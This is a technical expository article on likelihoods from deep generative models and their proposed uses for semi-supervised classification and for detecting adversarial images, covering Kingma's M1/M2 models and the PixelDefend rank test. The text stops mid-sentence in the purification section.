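# Likelihoods from deep generative models for detecting adversarial examples and for semi-supervised learning

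## Likelihood, the models that compute it, and the uses proposed for it

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns to represent the probability distribution of its training data. These models are best known for generating new images or text, but many can also compute the likelihood p(x) of an existing input x, which measures how probable x is under the learned distribution. Researchers have long wanted to use this likelihood in two ways. A low p(x) might indicate that an input is unlike the training data or has been tampered with, so that a classifier could decline to label it. Because computing p(x) requires no labels, a model might also learn the structure of a large unlabelled dataset and so help a classifier that has only a few labelled examples. Whether either use works depends on how p(x) should be interpreted, which is less obvious than the word "likelihood" suggests.

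### Density and probability

For continuous data, p(x) is a density: probability per unit of volume. A variable that falls evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 everywhere on that interval, because height times width must equal 1. A density above 1 is therefore no error. To get a probability one has to integrate over some region Ω:

$$P(\Omega) = \int_{\Omega} p(x)\,dx$$

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, stress that the density p(x) must be integrated over a region before it can be interpreted as a probability. The distinction between density and probability matters most in high dimensions, where a region of very high density can be so small that it holds almost no probability. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the standard example. The density of a D-dimensional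 standard Gaussian peaks at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie about √D from it, in a region called the typical set.

Density also depends on units. Dividing every pixel value by 256 shrinks the space and multiplies the density by 256 once for each value in the image. This particular change does not affect the ranking of images, but densities from models that use different pixel scales are not directly comparable.

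Pixels in digital images take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so a continuous density could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images, by putting ever narrower spikes on those values. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual remedy of adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value. Each image x then corresponds to a cube of volume 1, and integrating the density q over the cube gives a probability Q(x). By Jensen's inequality, the average log-density of an image's noisy copies cannot exceed log Q(x), so a model that scores well on noisy data also assigns high probability to the original discrete images.

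### Log-likelihood and bits per dimension

Whole images have such small probabilities that everyone works with the logarithm. To compare images of different sizes, researchers take the negative base-2 logarithm and divide by the number of input values D:

$$\text{bits per dimension}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

Fewer bits per dimension mean a more likely image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The best model in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) averaged 3.00 bits per dimension on images of this size. An image with exactly that score has a log-likelihood of −9,216 bits, or about −6,388 in natural logarithms, and a probability near 10⁻²⁷⁷⁴.

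Bits per dimension is a unit from data compression. A compression scheme built on the model would need about 3 bits for each colour value, compared with 8 in the raw file. A model that treats all possible images as equally likely also scores 8.00. Small differences on this scale correspond to large likelihood ratios. For two images of 3,072 values each, a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits, so the model assigns one image a likelihood about 2³⁰⁷ times higher.

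### Four ways to compute the number

Autoregressive models write the probability of an image as a product of conditionals, one pixel at a time in a fixed order:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The PixelCNN of van den Oord and colleagues is a convolutional network that outputs a distribution over the 256 possible levels of each colour value. Masks on its filters hide every pixel that comes later in the order, and within a pixel the green value may depend on the red, and the blue on both. The network evaluates all the conditionals of an existing image in parallel, but it has to generate new images pixel by pixel. Because the values are discrete, p(x) is a probability rather than a density and can't exceed 1. PixelCNN scored 3.14 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and a slower recurrent version reached the 3.00 mentioned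 above.

Normalizing flows use an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size, on which the designer places a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact density:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x^{T}}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of z under the Gaussian, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. For a general network, the determinant would take far too much computation. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) made it easy to compute with coupling layers. Each layer copies one part of its input, x₁, unchanged and transforms the rest, x₂, into x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are ordinary neural networks. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, and its log-determinant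 is the sum of the outputs of s. Real NVP achieved 3.49 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

Variational autoencoders, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, assume that a hidden code z generated the image. The likelihood is an integral over all possible codes, ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz, and with a neural network inside p(x|z) nobody can compute it exactly. A second network, the encoder q(z|x), guesses which codes could have produced x, and this yields the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

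$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. The first term rewards codes from which the model can reconstruct the image, and the second penalizes distributions over codes that differ from the prior p(z). The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the correct one for that image. This gap can vary between inputs, so a low score on an unusual image may reflect a poor approximation by the encoder as well as a low p(x).

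Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. The network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image, at every noise level. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) distinguishes two distributions that the same network defines. The first comes from reversing the process with fresh randomness at each step. Researchers can only bound its likelihood from below, again with an ELBO, and *Diffusion Models* (2022), a survey, notes that random sampling estimates this bound efficiently. The second comes from the probability-flow equation, a differential equation with no randomness. It acts as a normalizing flow in continuous time, so it gives an exact density by adding up small volume changes along a path, but this requires running a numerical solver for every image. With this method, *Score-Based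 Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) reports 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. A model can produce good images and still have a relatively poor likelihood. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), the type of diffusion model with state-of-the-art samples had a worse exact likelihood than a comparable type, about 3.45 bits per dimension against 3.13.

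### What maximum likelihood training promises

Autoregressive models and flows train by maximum likelihood: the optimiser adjusts the parameters θ until the average log-likelihood of the training data is as high as possible. The other two families usually maximise a bound on it or a related objective. Maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence from the true data distribution p* to the model:

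$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{*}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \int p^{*}(x)\log\frac{p^{*}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx = -\mathbb{E}_{p^{*}}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] - H(p^{*})$$

The entropy H(p*) doesn't depend on the model, so fitting the model only requires maximizing the average log-likelihood. With unlimited data and a family of models that contains the true distribution, the maximum is at p_θ = p*, but these conditions never hold for natural images.

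The formula weights every point by p*(x). Where real data occur and the model's density is close to zero, the loss is very large, so training forces the model to cover its data. Where real data never occur, the integrand is zero, and the model's density is limited only because total probability must equal 1. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single round Gaussian to data from several clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit covers all the clusters and puts a lot of probability in the empty space between them.

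They also show that such errors can barely affect the benchmark score. Mixing an excellent model with white noise, so that 99% of samples are noise, lowers the log-likelihood of a real image by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats. For an image with 3,072 values, that is roughly 0.002 bits per dimension.

Thresholding would still work with that mixture, because the noise is spread over so many possible images that each one has a tiny likelihood. It would fail if the error were more concentrated. Suppose a model assigns one millionth of its probability to a thousand plain grey images that never appear in the data. Each grey image then has a probability of at least 10⁻⁹, compared with roughly 10⁻²⁷⁷⁴ for an ordinary photograph. The average score on real data changes by only about one millionth of a natural-log unit, so maximum likelihood does little to prevent this error. Nalisnick and colleagues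 found errors of this kind in several trained networks, which assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to the object photographs they learned from.

### The two hopes

A classifier returns a label for whatever input it receives. Rotating a handwritten digit, in an example that Nalisnick and colleagues cite, can make a network predict a different digit with high confidence. Using a density model to guard against such errors is an idea older than deep learning. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, combined a classifier with a separate model of the input density for fault monitoring, where training data rarely cover every possible fault. A year later, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop argued more generally that novel inputs are an important source of error once a network is in routine use. He tested a quantitative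 measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

Bishop's rule is to fit a density to the training inputs, choose a threshold λ, and reject any x with p(x) ≤ λ, because a classifier probably saw too few examples in low-density regions to be reliable there. One can choose λ so that the accepted region holds, for example, 95% of the probability. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution. Bishop's rule selects the one with the highest densities, which assumes that an input is strange when its density is low.

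The other hope concerns labels, which are expensive where raw images are cheap. Suppose the data distribution is a mixture over classes:

$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

If the classes form separate clusters, unlabelled examples show where the clusters lie, and a few labels are enough to name them. Bayes' rule then turns the model into a classifier, since p(y|x) is proportional to p(y)p(x|y). Theis and colleagues argue that if the same parameters θ govern images and labels, a good estimate of θ has to fit the likelihood of all the images as well as the available labels. They add that this may fail in practice when the model doesn't match the data. Fitting the images should also help less if the directions in which they vary most have little to do with the classes. The choice of model family also matters. Dinh and colleagues observed in 2016 that autoregressive models have no natural hidden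 representation and that nobody had yet shown them to be useful for semi-supervised learning, whereas a variational autoencoder has a code z that a classifier can use.

### Adversarial examples and the measurement of detectors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) define the attacker's optimisation problem as finding the smallest change to an input x, in some norm, that changes the classifier's label. Many evaluations instead fix a perturbation budget ε and test whether any change within it fools the classifier. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget limits the change to each individual value, so ε = 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

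Yuan and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have the classifier's architecture and weights, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. When a detector screens the classifier's inputs, it matters even more whether the attacker knows about the detector. An oblivious attacker is unaware of it and tries only to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker knows about it and looks for an input that also keeps p(x) above λ. The models above make this search easier because they are differentiable, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the log-likelihood to raise it directly. A high detection rate against oblivious attackers is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure.

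One measure that recurs in the experiments is the false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags. If the accepted region really holds 95% of ordinary data, the rate is 5%. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false when abnormal inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is abnormal, a detector that catches every abnormal input still raises about fifty false alarms for each correct one.

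AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal input as more abnormal than a random ordinary one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores the ordinary input as more abnormal.

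Most of the image experiments use four collections, each with ten classes:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: grey pictures of clothing, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels.
- SVHN: colour crops of house-number digits from Google Street View, also 32 by 32 pixels.

A model trained on Fashion-MNIST can score MNIST digits without resizing because the images are the same size, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 can score SVHN images for the same reason.

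## A variational autoencoder that learns from mostly unlabelled images

The idea of training a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones dates back to the 1960s, according to *On semi-supervised learning* (2018). Fox-Roberts and Rosten (2014) noted in *Unbiased Generative Semi-Supervised Learning* that the results had often been disappointing, even though unlabelled data seem obviously useful. Generative methods were further limited because they relied on Gaussian mixtures and similar models, which need a very large number of components to describe complicated data. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) replaced these older models with the variational autoencoder. They built three versions, called M1, M2 and M1+M2.

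### The three models

M1 first trains an ordinary variational autoencoder on all the images, ignoring the labels. The encoder then turns each labelled image into a code z of 50 numbers, and a separate classifier trains on these codes. This is meant to make the classes easier to separate than they are in the pixels, but nothing in the autoencoder's training favours features that matter for the class.

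M2 includes the label in its generative model. To produce an image, it draws a class y from p(y), independently draws a code z from a standard Gaussian, and passes both to a decoder network that defines p(x|y,z). Because y already specifies the class, z can describe everything else, such as the slant of the handwriting. Kingma and colleagues checked this by inferring z from a test image, then holding it fixed while setting y to each of the ten digits in turn. The decoder produced ten different digits in the same style. When an image has no label, the model treats y as another hidden variable to infer.

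M1+M2 stacks the two. M1 trains first, and M2 then models M1's codes instead of the pixels. With z₁ for M1's code and z₂ for M2's, the joint distribution is

$$p(x,y,z_1,z_2) = p(y)\,p(z_2)\,p(z_1|y,z_2)\,p(x|z_1)$$

### The training objective of M2

For an image with a known label, the objective is the autoencoder's ELBO with y added:

$$\log p(x,y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y)}\left[\log p(x|y,z)\right] + \log p(y) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,p(z)\right) = B(x,y)$$

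For an image without a label, M2 needs a second encoder network, q(y|x), which assigns a probability to each class. Inserting the product q(y|x)q(z|x,y) into the ELBO and collecting terms gives

$$\log p(x) \ge \sum_y q(y|x)\,B(x,y) + H\left(q(y|x)\right) = U(x)$$

The sum averages the labelled bound over all the labels the image might have. On its own, it would be largest if q(y|x) put all its weight on the label with the highest bound. The entropy H is larger when the weight is more spread out, and the sum plus H is largest when q(y|x) is proportional to exp B(x,y). If the bound for some image is −100 nats for a 3, −102 for an 8, and far lower for every other digit, the best q(y|x) is about 88% for 3 and 12% for 8. The decoder's likelihoods therefore act as training targets for q(y|x) on unlabelled images.

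Kingma and colleagues use q(y|x) to classify new images, and this exposes a flaw in the two bounds. The network q(y|x) appears in U(x) but not in B(x,y), so the labelled images would never train the classifier directly. They could influence it only by changing the decoder. To fix this, the authors add an ordinary classification loss and maximise

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} B(x,y) + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} U(x) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\left[\log q(y|x)\right]$$

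Kingma and colleagues set α = 0.1·N in all experiments. They define N as the number of observations, although their table of MNIST results uses the same letter for the number of labels. Gordon and Hernández-Lobato (2017) adopted the objective in *Bayesian Semisupervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* and used the number of labelled points. The weight matters because identifying one of ten equally common classes takes only about 3.3 bits, a small part of an image's total log-likelihood. Kingma and colleagues note that the extra term also follows from the variational principle if one places a symmetric Dirichlet prior on the class probabilities.

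M2 requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, because the sum over y requires one evaluation of the bound per class for each unlabelled image. The stacked model reduces this computation by running M2 on short codes. At test time, q(y|x) alone supplies the label, so the likelihood isn't used. Gordon and Hernández-Lobato object to discarding the generative model at this stage. They argue that the encoder is only a tool for approximate inference and can't express uncertainty about the model's parameters.

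### Results on digits, house numbers and toys

In the main experiment, Kingma and colleagues took 50,000 MNIST training images, kept between 100 and 3,000 labels, with equal numbers for each digit, and hid the rest. They repeated this with several random selections of labels. The baselines include a transductive support vector machine (TSVM), which is trained to place its boundary where few unlabelled points lie, and the contractive autoencoder, another way of learning features without labels. The manifold tangent classifier and AtlasRBF, which had given some of the best results until then, are both designed to learn the low-dimensional surface on which the images lie. The table gives test error in percent.

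| Method | 100 labels | 600 labels | 1,000 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 25.81 | 11.44 | 10.7 | 6.04 |
| Convolutional network | 22.98 | 7.68 | 6.45 | 3.35 |
| TSVM | 16.81 | 6.16 | 5.38 | 3.45 |
| Contractive autoencoder | 13.47 | 6.3 | 4.77 | 3.22 |
| Manifold tangent classifier | 12.03 | 5.13 | 3.64 | 2.57 |
| AtlasRBF | 8.10 | – | 3.68 | – |
| M1 + TSVM | 11.82 | 5.72 | 4.24 | 3.49 |
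| M2 | 11.97 | 4.94 | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| M1+M2 | 3.33 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.18 |

With ten labels per digit, the stacked model made fewer than half as many errors as the best earlier method. M1 and M2 on their own only roughly matched the manifold tangent classifier. By 3,000 labels, a TSVM no longer did better on M1's features than on raw pixels, and M2 alone had fallen behind the convolutional network. The stacked model stayed ahead throughout, and its error with all the labels was 0.96%.

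The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the likelihood of the unlabelled images. Kingma and colleagues report no result for their classifier network trained on the labels alone, and no experiment that explains why stacking helped so much. Gordon and Hernández-Lobato made a more controlled comparison, though on synthetic data with two classes. A network trained on only six labelled points reached 83.6% accuracy. Their related generative model, with networks of the same depth and width, reached 99.2% using the same six labelled points and the rest of the 10,000 training points without labels.

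The other two image experiments used 1,000 labels each. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a TSVM had an error of 66.55% on the original features and 54.33% on M1's features, while the stacked model, M1+M2, had an error of 36.02%. On NORB, a dataset of toy photographs, M1's features reduced the TSVM's error from 26.00% to 18.79%. The paper gives no figure for the stacked model on NORB. The authors knew of no earlier semi-supervised results on either dataset, so they compared M1 and M1+M2 only with simple baselines that they ran themselves. The stacked model's error on SVHN is still high, but it is much lower than the errors of those baselines.

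### Why unlabelled images can inform a classifier

Theis and colleagues derive their case for fitting the images as well as the labels from Bayesian prediction. Let 𝒳 be all the training images and 𝒴 the available labels. The Bayesian prediction for a new image averages over every possible setting of the parameters θ:

$$p(y|x,\mathcal{X},\mathcal{Y}) = \int p(\theta|\mathcal{X},\mathcal{Y})\,p(y|x,\theta)\,d\theta$$

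With enough data, and under some assumptions, the single most probable θ gives nearly the same prediction. This θ maximises

$$\log p(\theta) + \log p(\mathcal{X}|\theta) + \log p(\mathcal{Y}|\mathcal{X},\theta)$$

The middle term is the likelihood of the images without their labels. If there are no labels and the prior is flat, it is the only term left. Theis and colleagues note that the argument can fail in practice if the model does not match the data, the optimiser does not find the maximum, or a single estimate of θ overfits. They cite Kingma and colleagues as an example of addressing the mismatch with a better image model.

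The argument also requires the middle term to carry information about the parameters that determine the labels. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe an analysis by Matthias Seeger in which this condition fails. One set of parameters generates the inputs, another generates the labels given the inputs, and the two are independent under the prior. The analysis implies that no amount of unlabelled data changes the posterior over the second set. M2 avoids this problem because its decoder p(x|y,z) helps determine both p(x) and, through Bayes' rule, p(y|x). A better fit to the unlabelled images therefore also changes the model's class probabilities.

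### Two Gaussians and one label

A one-dimensional example makes the benefit concrete. Suppose two classes are equally common and x follows a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at m for the positive class and at −m for the negative class. The density of the unlabelled data is

$$p(x) = \tfrac12\mathcal{N}(x;m,1) + \tfrac12\mathcal{N}(x;-m,1) = \mathcal{N}(x;0,1)\,e^{-m^2/2}\cosh(mx)$$

Replacing m with −m leaves this expression unchanged, so we can learn the size of m from unlabelled points but not its sign. The size is easy to estimate because the average of x² approaches 1 + m². If the average is 5, the centres are at 2 and −2, but we still don't know which one belongs to the positive class.

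A single label is usually enough. If a positive example lies at x = 2, the likelihood ratio in favour of m = 2 over m = −2 is exp(2·2·2) = e⁸, or about 3,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the positive class at any other x is then 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). The boundary is at zero, and the classifier makes 2.3% errors, the minimum possible for these overlapping clusters. However, the labelled example has a 2.3% chance of falling on the wrong side of zero, in which case the classifier swaps the two classes and is wrong 97.7% of the time. With three labels, and a rule that averages their evidence, the chance of swapping the classes is below 0.03%.

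In this version the designer has fixed the midpoint at zero, so learning m affects only how confident the classifier is on either side. If the midpoint is also unknown, it can be estimated by averaging the unlabelled points, so the unlabelled data also determine where the boundary is.

In the 1990s, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied the relative value of labelled and unlabelled samples in mixtures of this kind. They first assumed that the density of each class is known and only the class proportions are unknown. *Semi-Supervised Learning: the Case When Unlabeled Data is Equally Useful* (2020) recounts that labelled and unlabelled samples then play the same role in the rate of learning. In the Gaussian example, unlabelled points are nearly as accurate as labelled ones for estimating the share of the positive class. With centres known to be at ±2 and classes that are in fact equally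 common, the standard error is 0.050 from 100 labelled points and 0.056 for a simple estimate from the mean of 100 unlabelled points.

Castelli and Cover also considered the case where it is unknown which density belongs to which class. The excess error then falls exponentially with the number of labels, provided that the unlabelled sample grows faster than the exponential of that number. The shrinking chance of a reversal in the Gaussian example is an instance of this decay. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, by Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, describes the corresponding procedure, which other researchers had named Algorithm M. It uses unlabelled data to find the decision regions and labels only to assign a class to each region.

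How much labels help depends on how far apart the clusters are. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) calculates the best achievable accuracy for a high-dimensional Gaussian mixture and finds that most of the value comes from unlabelled data when the clusters are well separated. All of these results assume that the model family contains the true distribution.

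### When the clusters are not the classes

Suppose the two clusters stay at 2 and −2 but the label means something different. Now x measures an animal's size, the clusters are males and females, and animals larger than 2 are positive. The correct boundary is now at 2, in the middle of the upper cluster, and a quarter of the animals are positive. The model still assumes one Gaussian of variance 1 for each class, but it can estimate both centres and the class proportions.

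With plenty of labelled animals and no unlabelled ones, maximum likelihood puts the centres at the class averages, about 2.80 and −0.93, and estimates the proportions correctly. The resulting boundary is at about 1.23. The classifier calls some medium-sized animals large, and its error rate is 14%.

If we then add an enormous number of unlabelled animals, maximising the likelihood moves the model towards two equally weighted Gaussians at 2 and −2, which fit the animals' sizes perfectly, and moves the boundary towards zero. In the limit, the classifier labels nearly every male as large. The likelihood has improved, but the classifier's error has risen to 25%, which is no better than calling every animal small.

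Fabio Cozman and Ira Cohen derived the general rule in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006). If a fraction λ of the samples have labels, then with unlimited data the maximum-likelihood parameters approach

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_\theta\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x,y|\theta)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|\theta)\right]$$

When the model is correct, the true parameters maximise both expectations, and more data of either kind can only help in the long run. The two expectations can have different maxima if the model is wrong. Adding unlabelled data then lowers λ and moves the solution from the maximum for labelled data towards the maximum for unlabelled data. If the latter gives a worse classifier, enough unlabelled data will undo the benefit of the labels.

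Their main example, which uses invented figures, predicts a baby's sex from the mother's weight gain and whether she craved chocolate. In the true distribution, weight gain depends only on the craving. The classifier wrongly assumes that the two clues are independent once the sex is known. Trained on labelled data alone, it still learns the best possible rule, which is wrong about 15% of the time. Unlabelled data contain a correlation between craving and weight gain, which the classifier can explain only through the baby's sex, so it exaggerates how much the sexes differ. Its estimate of the chance of low weight gain rises from 0.60 to 0.78 for girls and falls from 0.25 to 0.07 for boys. As a result, it switches its prediction from boy to girl for mothers who craved chocolate but gained little weight, and its error rate rises to 22%.

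Unlabelled data can help even when the model is wrong. In another example, Cozman and Cohen use two Gaussian features and ignore a correlation of 0.8 between them in one class. Unlabelled data then raise the error from 7.4% to 8.1%. If the ignored correlation is −0.8 instead, unlabelled data improve the classifier. In practice, one rarely knows enough about how a model is wrong to predict whether unlabelled data will help or hurt.

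The effect of unlabelled data also depends on the number of labels. On Adult, a public database often used to test classifiers, Cozman and Cohen found that unlabelled records could help a simple classifier with 30 labels but made it worse when it had many more. With very few labels, estimates vary so much between samples that the stability gained from unlabelled data can outweigh the bias it adds. More labels reduce this variation, so the bias eventually dominates. M2's results on MNIST follow a similar pattern. It was far more accurate than the convolutional network with 100 labels but less accurate with 3,000, although the difference in architecture could also explain the change. Cozman and colleagues observed that unlabelled data tends to help in problems with many features and few labels, typically text classification and image understanding. They also suggested treating a loss of accuracy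 as a warning that the model's assumptions are wrong, and considering whether a few hundred well-chosen labels would be more useful than thousands of unlabelled samples.

### Higher likelihood and the naming of clusters

Even when the clusters match the classes, a model can give them the wrong class names. Kamal Nigam, Andrew McCallum and Tom Mitchell found this with text, in another chapter of the volume by Chapelle and colleagues. They sorted messages from five internet discussion groups about computing, using 3,000 unlabelled messages and as few as ten labelled ones. Their standard training algorithm reached 58% accuracy. A slower algorithm found parameters with a much higher likelihood but reached only 51% accuracy, because some clusters had the wrong class names. When the researchers matched each cluster to its proper class, accuracy rose to 67%.

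On these messages, higher likelihood went with better classification once the clusters were named correctly. In some other collections, Nigam and colleagues found that likelihood and accuracy were poorly correlated until they allowed each class to consist of several clusters. Their remedy for the naming problem takes little effort, because a person with some knowledge of the subject can identify a cluster from its ten most characteristic words, such as "jpeg", "image" and "gif".

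### Which way the causation runs

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a way to predict when unlabelled data could help. Their argument, which Mey and Loog summarise, assumes that the distribution of a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. If the input x causes the label y, p(x) describes the cause and p(y|x) the mechanism, so learning more about p(x) reveals nothing about p(y|x). If the label causes the input, p(x) describes the effect and depends on the mechanism, so unlabelled inputs can be informative. For predicting an illness, the argument therefore favours unlabelled data about symptoms, which the illness causes, over data about risk factors, which cause the illness.

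Handwritten digits look like a favourable case, since a writer normally chooses the digit before writing it, and M2 likewise generates the image from the class. In the size example, by contrast, the animal's measurement determines whether it counts as large. For many labels the causal direction is less clear. An annotator's opinion of a photograph is in one sense an effect of the photograph, even if the object in the picture is also a cause of the pixels.

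Mey and Loog point out that unlabelled data can help even if p(x) carries no information about p(y|x). A classifier's average error depends on how often each input occurs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. A restricted classifier that has to make mistakes somewhere can then be trained to make them where inputs are rare.

### Flexible decoders and the later models

In the Gaussian example, the assumed bell shape determines how to divide the data into two parts. A decoder made of neural networks imposes much weaker assumptions. This reduces the risk that the model can't represent the data, but many divisions of the data can then fit equally well, including some unrelated to the classes.

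M2 can leave y unused and describe the whole image with z. Willetts, Doherty and colleagues explain in *Semi-unsupervised Learning of Human Activity using Deep Generative Models* (2018) that this can happen when there are no labels at all. Either q(y|x) returns the prior class probabilities for every image, or it assigns every image to the same class. In both cases, M2 becomes close to an ordinary autoencoder.

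They also tested the model on MNIST with 100 labels for each of five digits and none for the other five. They gave the model extra classes for the unlabelled digits and, at test time, named each of these classes after the most common digit in it. M2 reached 82% accuracy in the best of ten runs. A modified model, which gave each class its own Gaussian distribution over z instead of one shared by all classes, reached 94%. Restoring some cluster structure to the hidden code thus helped with the digits that had no labels.

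The best-known direct successors appeared in 2016 in *Auxiliary Deep Generative Models*, by Lars Maaløe and colleagues. These models added another hidden variable to make the encoder's approximation more flexible. Gordon and Hernández-Lobato credited M2 and the auxiliary models with state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks, but both kinds of model classified new inputs with the encoder and did not use the generative part after training. Other researchers later replaced the autoencoder with normalizing flows.

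## The PixelCNN likelihood test for adversarial images, and the attack that defeated it

Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others, even ones with a different architecture. This suggests that the examples share some property that does not depend on any single classifier. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that this property is low density, meaning that an adversarial image looks like its original to a person but lies where the training distribution puts very little probability. Classifiers would then fail on adversarial images for the reason Bishop gave for novel inputs, much as a classifier trained on MNIST digits would struggle with house numbers.

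If the hypothesis holds, a defender needs only a model of ordinary images and can ignore the attack and the classifier. Song and colleagues chose a PixelCNN because it computes exact likelihoods and was among the best image models of the time. They preferred it to detectors that rely on the classifier's uncertainty, since an attacker who can exploit a classifier's flaws may also be able to make it look certain.

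### The rank test

A score of, say, 4.2 bits per dimension means little by itself, so the test compares each new image with the training images. It first computes the PixelCNN likelihood of all N training images X₁, …, X_N and of the new image X′. It then counts the training images that are no more likely than the new one:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[p(X_i) \le p(X')\right]$$

The count gives a p-value:

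$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

Suppose there are nine training images, with 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 and 4.1 bits per dimension, and a new image scores 3.7. Only the training image at 4.1 is less likely than the new one, so T = 1 and p = 2/10 = 0.2. A new image at 5.0 is less likely than all nine, so T = 0 and p = 0.1, the smallest possible value with nine images. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00002.

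If the new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, and the model treats all N + 1 images alike, every rank is equally likely. Flagging images with p ≤ 0.05 then produces a false positive rate of 5%. The second condition does not strictly hold, because the PixelCNN learned from the training images but not the new one. A model that had memorised its training set would give nearly every new image a small p-value. Song and colleagues checked for this and found that the p-values of clean test images were almost uniform.

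### What the test flagged

The researchers altered CIFAR-10 test images in five ways, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps. They targeted a ResNet, a standard convolutional classifier, that had 92% accuracy on clean images.

- Random noise adds a random whole number between −8 and 8 to each value.
- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the classifier's loss and moves every value by the full 8 steps in the direction that increases the loss.
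- The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this with smaller steps and clips the result to the budget. It is also known as projected gradient descent (PGD).
- DeepFool treats the classifier's decision boundaries as locally flat and moves the image just across the nearest one.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change that produces an error.

The rank test worked especially well on random noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes than DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images were also clearly not uniform, but these images were harder to separate from clean ones.

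This ordering doesn't match the harm to the classifier. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the ResNet's accuracy to 0%, yet the test detected it less reliably than it detected random noise, which left accuracy at 87%. The likelihood seems to have measured how much an attack changed the pixels, and an attack can greatly reduce accuracy with only small changes.

The result for noise is also a problem for the hypothesis itself, because it shows that low density isn't enough to cause errors. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, while 9,874 of the same images did with added noise. A detector with its threshold at 4.5 would therefore reject almost every noisy image, although the ResNet classifies most of them correctly.

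Song and colleagues replied that robustness to noise is a property of particular networks and doesn't follow from the data. To show this, they defined an artificial classifier that gives the ResNet's prediction for images below 4.5 bits per dimension and a random label for images above it. They calculated that it would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images but only 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. The example proves that a classifier can be accurate on clean data and still fail in low-density regions, but it doesn't show that low density is why real classifiers fail on adversarial images.

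The researchers write in their conclusion that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning it easily detects changes that lower the likelihood but not changes that raise it. The rank test has the same limitation by construction, since an altered image that is more likely than most training images gets a p-value near 1 and passes.

### Moving images back towards high density

Rejecting a suspicious image is not always enough, because the user may still need a label. Song and colleagues therefore also proposed purification, which changes the image slightly to make it more likely and then passes it to an ordinary classifier. Ideally, the purifier would solve

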